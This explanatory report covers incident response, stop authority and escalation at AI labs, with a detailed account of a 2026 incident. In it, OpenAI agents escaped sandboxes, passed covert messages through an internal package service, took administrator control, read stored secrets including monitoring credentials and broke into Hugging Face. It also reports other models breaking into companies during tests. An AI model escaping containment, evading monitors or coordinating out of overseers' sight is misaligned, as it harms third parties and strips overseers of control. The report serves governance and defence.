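# Stop authority, escalation and safety-incident response in AI labs

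## What stop authority, escalation and incident response mean in an AI lab

An AI lab, also called a frontier developer, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Incident response is what the company does when a model, or the work on it, goes wrong. It includes noticing the problem, passing the warning on, stopping whatever is running, telling the people affected, and later deciding that work may resume. Stop authority is the recognised right to halt work without first getting permission. Escalation means passing a warning to people with more authority or expertise, under set conditions and within a set time. Airlines, oil companies and computer-security teams have done these things for decades. AI labs began writing down their procedures around 2023, and several had to use them in 2026.

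### Where the work can stop

A model goes through roughly five stages on its way to public release. A lab can stop at any of them, but stopping means something different at each stage.

In pre-training, the first stage, software running on thousands of chips spends weeks or months adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) until the model predicts huge quantities of text and other data well. The model does very little in the world during this stage, so the case for stopping rests mostly on what people expect the finished model to be able to do. For example, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision. This was a postponement rather than a stop partway through,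 so it avoided wasting a half-finished run.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training software adjusts it according to its score. During these attempts the model writes code, runs it and opens files. Labs confine this activity to sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything else. Stopping an RL run halts the model's learning as well as its actions, which matters because a model that earns high scores by cheating will tend to cheat more as the run continues.

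In an evaluation, staff give the model tasks to test what it can do, including things they would never let it do for a customer, such as breaking into computers. They often switch off some safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about the model's ability.

Internal deployment is a lab's own use of a model, often before public release, for work such as writing code or running experiments. At this stage a lab can withhold one use and allow the rest. For example, Lotz reported that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable.

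Release is the stage that outsiders see. A lab can cancel a launch, and it can restrict or withdraw a model that customers already use if it still controls access. Once it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

For a long time, people also expected trouble to arise at the release stage. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early and detailed plan for incident response at AI labs, but covered only models already in customers' hands. In one of its invented scenarios, the harm depends on users having access to the model. A company lets its users send many more requests per hour, and they build autonomous agents on top of the model. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team learns of this from the press, calls an emergency meeting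 and restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers. Some months later, the company lifts the limit again.

Incident response can no longer start at launch, because a model that acts through tools can cause damage as soon as it has a computer to act on, and it has one from reinforcement learning onwards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from 2026. Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test of its hacking skills. Meta reported that a misconfigured test had let its Muse model onto the internet, where it broke into another company. Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident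 and the road ahead* (2026), the company never intended to release the model that drove the attack, so a response plan that starts on launch day would not have covered it.

### An alert at ten past two

In a hypothetical case, a lab leaves a model working overnight on a set of programming problems, in a sandbox with no internet connection. At 2.10 a.m. the monitoring software pages the engineer on call because one copy of the model seems to have received a reply from a computer outside the company.

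A safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or the work on it, caused or nearly caused serious harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either through luck or because someone caught the problem late. At 2.10 the engineer cannot tell whether she has either one. If the copy found a gap in the sandbox and downloaded a software manual, that would be a near miss, because it could have used the same gap to do something much worse. If it found a password online and used it to log in to a stranger's server, there is a victim. The monitor may also have misread a line in a log, in which case nothing happened.

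Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that regulators and incident databases disagree on whether near misses count as incidents and whether someone must actually have been harmed. On their reading, the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier models, mostly require harm before a developer has to report. International aviation rules, by contrast, require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame.

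Some evidence suggests that leaving out near misses loses real cases. Gomez and colleagues tested ten documented incidents against their own criteria for identifying cases that need an international response. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which had done modest harm but could have done severe harm. The near-miss criterion was the one that caught it. The sample is small, and the same people chose the incidents and wrote the criteria. Still, a definition that requires confirmed harm would be no use to the engineer at 2.10. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a practical way around this problem. The company's incident response plan uses broad definitions suited to quick decisions, and staff determine separately whether the law requires a report.

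If the engineer has stop authority, she can end the test herself; otherwise she has to call the test's owner, who is asleep and has a deadline on Friday. Stopping would clearly lose a night of computing and perhaps delay the schedule, while the harm is only a possibility, and anyone who needs permission has to argue for stopping in the middle of the night. Under a default-to-pause rule, work stops unless someone shows in time that the alert is false. OpenAI adopted such a rule after the July incident. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish a false positive within 30 minutes of the page. Under this rule, the invented test would stop at 2.40 even if the engineer were still unsure.

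Stop authority, as the term is used here, belongs to people whose decision to stop work could otherwise be refused, and it exists to prevent such refusals. A chief executive who postpones a training run is not exercising stop authority, because hardly anyone could have refused him.

She knows the lab's computers well, but she needs someone else to judge whether the model stumbled on the gap or learned in training to look for gaps. Suppose the lab's rule is that any outside connection from a closed sandbox must be reported to a security engineer and a researcher on model behaviour within fifteen minutes. She then knows when to escalate, whom to tell and how quickly. Stopping the test and escalating are separate acts, and she has to do both. If she stops the test without telling anyone, a colleague will see a dead job in the morning and restart it. The model will keep running while people read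 her messages unless she stops the test as well.

At eight o'clock the owner of the test arrives and wants to restart it. Restart criteria are the conditions that must hold before stopped work resumes. Ideally the lab wrote them before anything went wrong, because by now most people in the room want to resume. In this case, the criteria might require engineers to close the gap, someone outside the team to check the repair, and someone to search the logs of earlier tests for the same trick. Real criteria are often looser. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which carries an Associated Press report, Amodei said the company will extend its delay in pre-training if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company that wants to resume therefore also decides whether it has made enough progress to do so.

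### Rules, and what people expect to happen

So far the engineer has used only procedural remedies, meaning written rules, roles or deadlines. A cultural remedy is meant to change what people expect to happen to them if they use those procedures.

Suppose that last spring a colleague of hers stopped a run over a false alarm. His team lost its turn on the chips, and his manager brought it up in his annual review. She still has the right to stop the test, but she decides to watch it until seven instead. She lacks psychological safety, the belief within a team that members can raise a problem or admit an error without punishment. Psychological safety is one part of a safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine how people treat safety when it conflicts with other goals.

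The opposite failure is also possible. Her colleagues would thank her for stopping the test, but their goodwill does not help much because nobody has ever told her which command ends it cleanly, and the first number on the call list belongs to someone who left in March.

This is why proposals usually pair the two. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a governance proposal for a single centralised project to build artificial general intelligence, combines emergency pauses that either technical staff or leadership can trigger with protected channels for warnings, formal ways to dissent and stronger whistleblower protection. These channels and protections are meant to make the pauses usable. They are also written provisions, so the line between procedures and expectations is blurred, since an organisation that wants to change expectations mostly has to begin by writing something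 down. The distinction is perhaps most useful to outsiders judging a lab, who can check a procedure by reading it but have to ask people what they expect, or watch what they do when an alert comes in.

Some of the pressure against stopping falls on the whole company, so changes within a team can't remove it. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks to a lab that withdraws or restricts a model, and add that more careful companies may fall behind less careful ones. Amodei allows for both voluntary and compulsory restraint when he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

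### Where the idea came from

The right to stop work came from industry. Toyota gave assembly workers a cord that could halt the line, and offshore oil companies let anyone on a rig stop work. The term "safety culture" came from nuclear power. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster, and the term then spread to other dangerous industries.

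The step-by-step approach to incident response comes mainly from computer security. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of machines on the early internet, and within weeks Carnegie Mellon University had set up a Computer Emergency Response Team. Security teams later developed the routine that O'Brien and colleagues applied to AI in September 2023: prepare, monitor, execute, then recover and learn. Preparation includes settling who will have the authority to decide.

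A different line of work began that same month. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first frontier safety policy to September 2023. In such a policy, a developer publishes which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and when it will stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had introduced the idea earlier that year, and Anthropic was the first to adopt it. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, calls the underlying promise an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay development or release if they are not. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a policy that graded models from low to critical risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only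 if it scored "high" or below.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact" and development as the activities that enhance the technology. An overnight test of an unreleased model does not fit either definition well.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development; Cohere's had neither. These conditions apply when evaluations show that a model has become able to do something dangerous before the safeguards are ready, and there is usually time for a committee to meet. An on-call engineer has a different problem, for which the routines of computer security are a closer precedent.

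Labs used both kinds of document during the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating most of its capable models (described in Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*), and Anthropic's delay in November. The early results give some reason for doubt. OpenAI had an incident response plan before July 2026, but it later said that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Its remedies include clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules are sensible, but nearly all of them are procedural, and it is unclear whether writing a procedure changes what people do.

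## The 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of OpenAI's response

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times in the seven weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the work continued or resumed within days. Nearly all the public evidence about who saw what comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a blog post on August 26. The public record covers the models' actions in detail but includes little about what the staff were thinking.

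### From the first sighting to the restart

In May OpenAI was training several research models and had accidentally given them some impossible tasks. On May 12 one agent (a copy of a model working on its own through software tools) left a note in a shared internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into an unintended message board. Agents also exploited flaws in the service to get past the controls and reach the internet, in May and again in July.

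According to OpenAI's technical report, around May 26 an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told, or whether it could have halted the training. Nobody paused the training, though whoever ran it could presumably have done so if they knew what the team had noticed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew up a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. By his dates, the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model on June 11, with access to the same service and to the messages already there. This appears to be the model that later led the attack.

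On June 27 a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. On-call responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They also found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to move through the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before, but OpenAI seems to have discovered this only in July.

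Late on July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service offline. Responders opened a security incident on July 5 and this time found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken control. They had the power to shut the service down and revoke the agents' credentials, and they did both. They had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7, but OpenAI has not said who approved this. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days before the incident opened.

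### The break-in and the response

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers and copied private code. Nobody at OpenAI knew, so nobody there could decide to stop it. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions and ends on the same day as OpenAI's. It begins on July 9 because it includes the agents' route through other companies' systems.

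Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), Hugging Face suspected an AI agent but did not learn whose it was until the following week. On July 17 (July 16, according to Willison), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, relaying Reuters reporting, dates the two companies' first communication, presumably about the attack itself, to around July 20. By then Hugging Face had brought in the FBI.

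The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. It concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own network and was not directly related to Hugging Face. Some of these agents were running on a different unreleased model. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account for themselves.

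On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. OpenAI learned from this that the two companies were investigating the same attack. It blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and announced its involvement on July 21.

The research model took longer to stop. By July 23 staff had reported all workloads involving its family of models shut down and had locked away the weights. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running the model) for it and for models derived from it. On July 29 staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which suggests that the company did not have a full list of where its models were running. OpenAI's wider pauses in training came later.

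These dates give the following delays, counting the first sighting as May 26.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees messages and internet access, about May 26 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym, July 19 | about 54 |
| Same sighting | OpenAI halts the research model, July 25 | about 60 |
| On-call staff let the test continue, June 27 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym, July 19 | 22 |
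| Evaluations resume, July 7 | Agents get into Hugging Face, July 11 | 4 |
| Intrusion begins, July 11 | Alert at OpenAI, July 19 | 8 |
| Intrusion begins, July 11 | OpenAI makes the link, July 20 | 9 |
| Alert at OpenAI, July 19 | Public disclosure, July 21 | 2 |
| OpenAI makes the link, July 20 | OpenAI halts the research model, July 25 | 5 |

If the brief interruption of July 5 counts as a stop, the first figure falls to about 40 days. The eight days to detection, if anything, overstate OpenAI's performance, since its monitoring never caught the Hugging Face intrusion as such. Hugging Face might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI anyway, because its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service. Once OpenAI knew, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, which is the part of its response that looks best.

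### Four kinds of failure

OpenAI's fullest admission is that a warning never reached the responsible leaders, but the wording differs slightly between its two documents. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Metz and Stone reported this version in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. In the blog post, OpenAI changed "could" to "should".

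The company has not explained why the people who knew about the message board did not tell those leaders, and it is not entirely clear who knew in July. After the Black Hat talk, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cleared the message board by July 6. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that the company discovered the messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them. OpenAI's later blog post instead describes the loss of the messages as a side effect of rebuilding the service. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". If responders deleted the messages on purpose, someone in the July response must have known about them, and the leaders' ignorance would be harder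 to explain.

In a New York Times story that DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, two unnamed employees say they emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The Times saw the messages. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. If the employees' account is right, executives who could have acted on the warning rejected it. That would be a more serious failure than a lost message, and clearer escalation rules would not have prevented it.

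The June 27 alert could not stop the test by itself. It reached people who understood much of what they were seeing, and the test still continued. The evidence doesn't settle whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop it. OpenAI writes that they "advised" that a stop was unnecessary, so someone else may have made the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff themselves determined that no stop was needed. Either way, the test would keep running unless someone argued for stopping it. OpenAI's new default-to-pause rule reverses that presumption for the most severe alerts.

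Nobody outside OpenAI can say why its employees judged as they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from any employee. OpenAI also asked its outside investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they did not review the June decision.

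The early-July work on the package service closed the flaw that responders had found and removed a credential that many agents shared. OpenAI believed that this had solved the problem, but it fixed only the symptom, because the agents still had reasons to look for a way out. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The main research model had also trained during the weeks when the message board existed, and agents running this model rebuilt the board on July 8. OpenAI concedes that it had not yet understood the wider implications of the messages or of the internet access.

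An employee quoted anonymously by TIME, in remarks relayed by The Decoder, described the same habit more generally. The employee said that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the hole. Patching is reasonable when the hole is the problem, but if a model keeps searching, closing one hole is little guide to how soon it will find the next. In this case, the model did so less than two days after the rebuild.

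OpenAI restarted the evaluations on July 7 without knowing the cause of the incident. Responders knew how agents had taken over the service, but the leaders did not know that agents were cooperating, and nobody seems to have established why they kept attacking the service. Mowshowitz, in *What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace*, calls letting the models continue "utterly insane". OpenAI does not concede that restarting was a mistake, and writes only that evaluations resumed with the mitigations in place. However, its promise to clarify who approves a restart suggests that this was unclear in July. A modest condition for restarting, such as reading every alert about the service from the previous two weeks, would probably have turned up the June 27 finding.

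In the technical report's plan of action, OpenAI addresses the first two failures more directly than the others. It promises predefined triggers for escalation, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, as well as tools for halting a whole type of test across the company and a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. Much of this was not yet in place when the report was published. Under "Changes made", OpenAI describes tools that it "is developing" and a protocol that "will" define who decides what.

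All four failures followed an earlier decision to run these tests with many safeguards off and little supervision. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted by WVPE, objects to talk of AI going rogue for this reason: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." The tests may have required switching safeguards off, but they could still have been monitored. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that models under evaluation ran on a system that nobody monitored by default. OpenAI confirms that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, did not cover the evaluations in this incident.

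### What hindsight may exaggerate

A list of missed warnings looks damning because it leaves out everything else staff were looking at. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its on-call staff received in June, or how many they were right to dismiss. Four people familiar with its procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Willison (2026), who does not excuse the incident, can see how someone might miss "a tiny subset of your training agents" leaving each other messages in filenames.

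Hindsight probably distorts the May sighting most. It concerned training runs rather than the July hacking tests, and OpenAI has found no connection between the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on May 26 and the later intrusion. The 54 days are therefore counted from a sign that models were escaping their limits, which did not show that they would attack another company. The handling of the June alert is harder to excuse, although activity resembling hacking is to be expected in a hacking test. Stopping the test that day might only have delayed the intrusion. If staff had patched the service and restarted two days later, as they did in July, the agents could well have found another way out.

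This defence is weakest for the restart. By July 5 responders had direct evidence that agents had seized control of an internal service, and they could have recognised that as serious without foreseeing the Hugging Face incident. The tests were already stopped, so waiting another week to find out why it had happened would have done little more than delay them.

Hindsight can also make OpenAI look better. The company writes that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on an unfamiliar case. An early page is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the responders of June 27 had the chance to act two weeks before the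 break-in.

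## Preparing definitions, severity levels, playbooks and drills

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the hacking test go on. A rule written in advance could have spared them that judgement. It might have classed agents talking over an unapproved channel as an incident and required staff to stop the test. To use such a rule, a lab needs to define an incident, set severity levels, write instructions for each level and have its staff practise using them.

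### Three definitions

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The archive copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
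- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur before anyone is harmed.

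The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in full in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has broadly criticized many of these terms as vague or undefined. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers only high-risk AI systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report under a separate article, which the guidance does not cover.

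The definition in OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan is broader than either. OpenAI's governance framework describes the plan but doesn't give the definition's wording, so outsiders can't tell exactly which events count as incidents.

The differences matter most when something has gone wrong but nobody has yet been hurt. If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights, SB 53 doesn't require the lab to report it until death or injury follows, and the lab may never learn of the injury because the model is by then running on someone else's computers. As the AI Act is worded, the lab must report the theft only if it counts as serious harm to property. OpenAI's broad plan should cover the theft, but the company also has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. A model that hacks its own developer could fall under both plans, so someone has to decide beforehand which team leads.

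The message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May was a real near miss inside a lab. It had hurt nobody, so it appears to fall outside the AI Act. Under SB 53, only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The exception for tests would not, because the agents were in training at the time. Someone would still have to decide whether notes about a missing file were "deceptive techniques" and whether they showed an increased risk of catastrophe, and an on-call engineer can't be expected to work that out.

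Even the Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify under the two laws. It killed nobody, and its known damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53's fourth kind of incident might apply, since the agents also attacked OpenAI's controls, but they did so during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about which behaviour that test was designed to elicit. Under the AI Act, the classification would again depend on how serious the harm to property was. An operational definition should include all three events without waiting for the legal answer.

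OpenAI's plan may also have a gap here. The company writes that its framework's risk processes apply to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the July attack. A lab's definition should explicitly include research models, from the first training run in which they can use tools.

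### Harms that accumulate

Gomez and colleagues argue that definitions built around single events will miss some harms, however low the threshold. One example is the chatbot Grok, whose users generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. They suggest that one image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while the whole pattern might rate 4 or 5. Another example is OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Each conversation may look minor on its own.

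They propose grouping incidents that occur within a set period and share a root cause, then grading the severity of the group as a whole. EU rules on computer failures at financial firms already require this kind of grouping.

The argument is sound in outline, but the paper's test of it is less convincing. Both examples are rated "escalate", which normally requires Level 4 severity, yet neither reached Level 4 in any category of harm. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way of combining these scores. Grouping alone therefore can't have produced the result. Someone presumably judged that several 3s amounted to a 4, and the paper acknowledges that other assessors might have disagreed.

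Gomez and colleagues' reading of SB 53 also needs qualifying. The phrase "single incident" is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it does not restrict every kind of critical safety incident. They also cite the law's whistleblower section, under which a theft of weights can count as a critical safety incident if it damages property, but the definition that governs companies' reports requires death or injury. On this point, the reporting duty is even narrower than they suggest.

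Grouping works poorly where harm is continuous, as with the ChatGPT figures, because there are no separate events to group and the alarm would never switch off. Here the paper suggests following banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A lab could do the same with signs of distress among its users, but it would first need agreed categories and enough data to know what is normal.

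None of the paper's ten cases is a near miss inside a lab, but events at OpenAI support the argument rather well. Staff found problems with the same package service in May, June and July, and apparently handled each discovery separately. If a rule had grouped every alert about one system over 60 days, the July 5 responders would have had the earlier findings from the start. The right grouping is easy to pick in hindsight, but a lab would have to choose a few in advance, such as by model, internal service or method of escape.

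### The four stages

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their 2023 plan for models on the market, but most of it carries over to training and testing.

Preparation means working out what could go wrong, choosing the triggers for action, and writing a response plan that states each person's role and which decisions are theirs. In one example, the trigger is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff then call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model. A lab that promises customers a minimum uptime should also exempt emergencies in its contracts, or it will come under pressure to bring a dangerous model back.

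**Monitoring and analysis** means collecting data on those triggers and sorting the alerts. Some alerts are false, and some are what security teams call benign positives, where the activity is real but approved, as in a penetration test. When an AI lab runs a hacking test, approved hacking triggers alerts constantly, so staff can mistake an attack on the lab's own network for part of the test. They need to know which targets the approval covers, because hacking any other target is not benign.

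**Execution** covers judging the severity, containing the damage and removing the cause. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing the damage from removing the cause because disabling a user's account may contain an incident without changing what the model can do. OpenAI's repair of the package service in early July was containment in this sense.

**Recovery and follow-up** covers the decision to restore service, notices to customers, and a review of the root cause and why earlier planning missed it.

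Another of their invented scenarios shows how much depends on the first stage. At 1 a.m. a released model begins hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power, and about 15% of answers become irrelevant. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once users have marked 3% of answers unsatisfactory. But users see only about a tenth of the bad answers, so by the scenario's figures the limit can't trip until around 30% of answers are bad, perhaps an hour or more later. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the team leader checks the playbook, finds that she may act without them, and starts an emergency shutdown.

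Since 2023 the law has made part of this compulsory. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about monitoring. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign must follow news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the code, explains that record-keeping has to start early because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. OpenAI lost the agents' messages this way when it rebuilt the package service.

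OpenAI's published plan follows the same broad sequence as the 2023 proposal, though both may have drawn on standard practice in computer security. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge whether the event is an incident, grade it and notify the appropriate teams, and responders look for the root cause. The plan is weakest on the final review. OpenAI says only that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed", while O'Brien and colleagues treat the review as a normal part of the work. If reviews are optional, near misses are the most likely to go without one, since nobody outside the lab is asking what happened.

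### An example of a severity table

An incident's severity level determines whom to tell, how fast, and what to do. OpenAI's framework mentions severity but doesn't set out the levels. The table below shows example levels for an imaginary lab. Its 30-minute limit follows OpenAI's default-to-pause rule, and the other times are guesses that a real lab would need to test.

| Level | Trigger | Whom to tell | Time limit | Default action |
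|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misbehaviour inside the sandbox | A model cheats on a task or ignores an instruction, without trying to get past a security boundary | The run's owner | Next working day | Continue; save the logs |
| 2. Attempted escape or lost monitoring | A model tries and fails to cross a boundary, or the monitoring of a run stops working | On-call engineer and the run's owner | 1 hour | Pause unless the engineer records a reason to continue |
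| 3. Boundary crossed | A model makes an unapproved outside connection, uses a credential nobody gave it, or coordinates with other agents over an unapproved channel | The above, plus on-call security, a researcher on model behaviour and the head of incident response | 15 minutes to tell them; 30 minutes from the alert to show it is false | Pause the run and any others sharing the same environment |
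| 4. Harm or loss of control | A model enters another organisation's system or takes over an internal one, someone copies weights out, or a run ignores the stop command | The above, plus the chief executive or a deputy, the legal team and anyone affected | At once; within 15 minutes inside the lab | Stop every run of the model and revoke its credentials before looking for the cause |

The triggers are things an engineer can see on a screen. Legal terms are much harder to apply under time pressure, so Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend choosing measurable stand-ins in advance. The EU's rules for financial firms use such measures, including a failure that lasts more than 24 hours or affects more than 100,000 clients. Health authorities have an even simpler trigger, a single case of smallpox, which obliges a country to notify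 the World Health Organization.

Three further rules would make the table harder to misuse. Staff who are unsure which of two levels applies use the higher one until they know more. A second Level 2 alert about the same system within 60 days becomes Level 3. Permission to run a hacking test never lowers the severity level of anything that happens outside the approved targets.

Under this table, the engineer with the 2.10 a.m. alert has a Level 3 incident. OpenAI's on-call staff would also have had one on June 27, when they investigated an alert and found agents using the message board. They would have had half an hour to show that the alert was false, and could not have done so because it was real. The takeover that responders found on July 5 would be Level 4, which would have required them to stop the model everywhere as well as repair the service.

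The obvious drawback is unnecessary stops. O'Brien and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many alarms start to assume the next one is false. A lab can estimate the problem with little effort by grading the past three months of alerts with the table and counting how many would have required a pause. If there would have been one a night, staff will soon learn to call everything Level 2, and the lab should rewrite the triggers before that happens.

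### Playbooks, rotas and drills

A playbook is a list of written steps for one kind of incident. For an escape from a sandbox, it would give the command that ends the run, where staff must save the logs before using that command, and a list of everywhere the model is running. OpenAI seems to have lacked such a list in July. A playbook should also have a page for events the other pages don't cover. O'Brien and colleagues suggest general severity thresholds, temporary measures to use while investigating, and the names of people to call.

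An on-call rota sets out who responds at night and who takes over if that person doesn't answer. A lab needs one for researchers as well as security staff, because a security engineer may be able to close a gap without knowing why the model searched for it. It also needs deputies for anyone whose approval a playbook requires, so that the response isn't delayed when that person can't be reached. Rotas also wear people out, and O'Brien and colleagues link data overload in security teams to burnout, high turnover and poor performance.

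Drills come in two main forms. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident. In a live drill, someone triggers a real alert without warning, and the staff on duty have to stop a real run, preferably a cheap one. Staff can discover in a tabletop exercise that two teams each expect the other to lead, but they need a live drill to find out whether the stop command still works.

In the October 2024 version of its frontier safety policy, Anthropic promised to run drills for incidents such as a security breach involving model weights, and for having to pause training. OpenAI's published account of incident response mentions no drills. Outsiders can't easily judge a promise to hold drills unless the lab also publishes results, such as how long the stop took, how many copies of the model kept running and what the lab has since fixed. Stop times in drills could be compared with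 OpenAI's response on July 19, when responders took about five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the tests.

The strongest case for tabletop exercises is that they find faults in documents. The exercise by Gomez and colleagues, a kind of tabletop conducted on paper, showed that a severity scale could not combine different harms. There is less evidence that preparation speeds up a real response. O'Brien and colleagues cite Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who credited preparation with reducing red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot. He may well be right, but he was describing his own company's work, and preparation includes more than drills.

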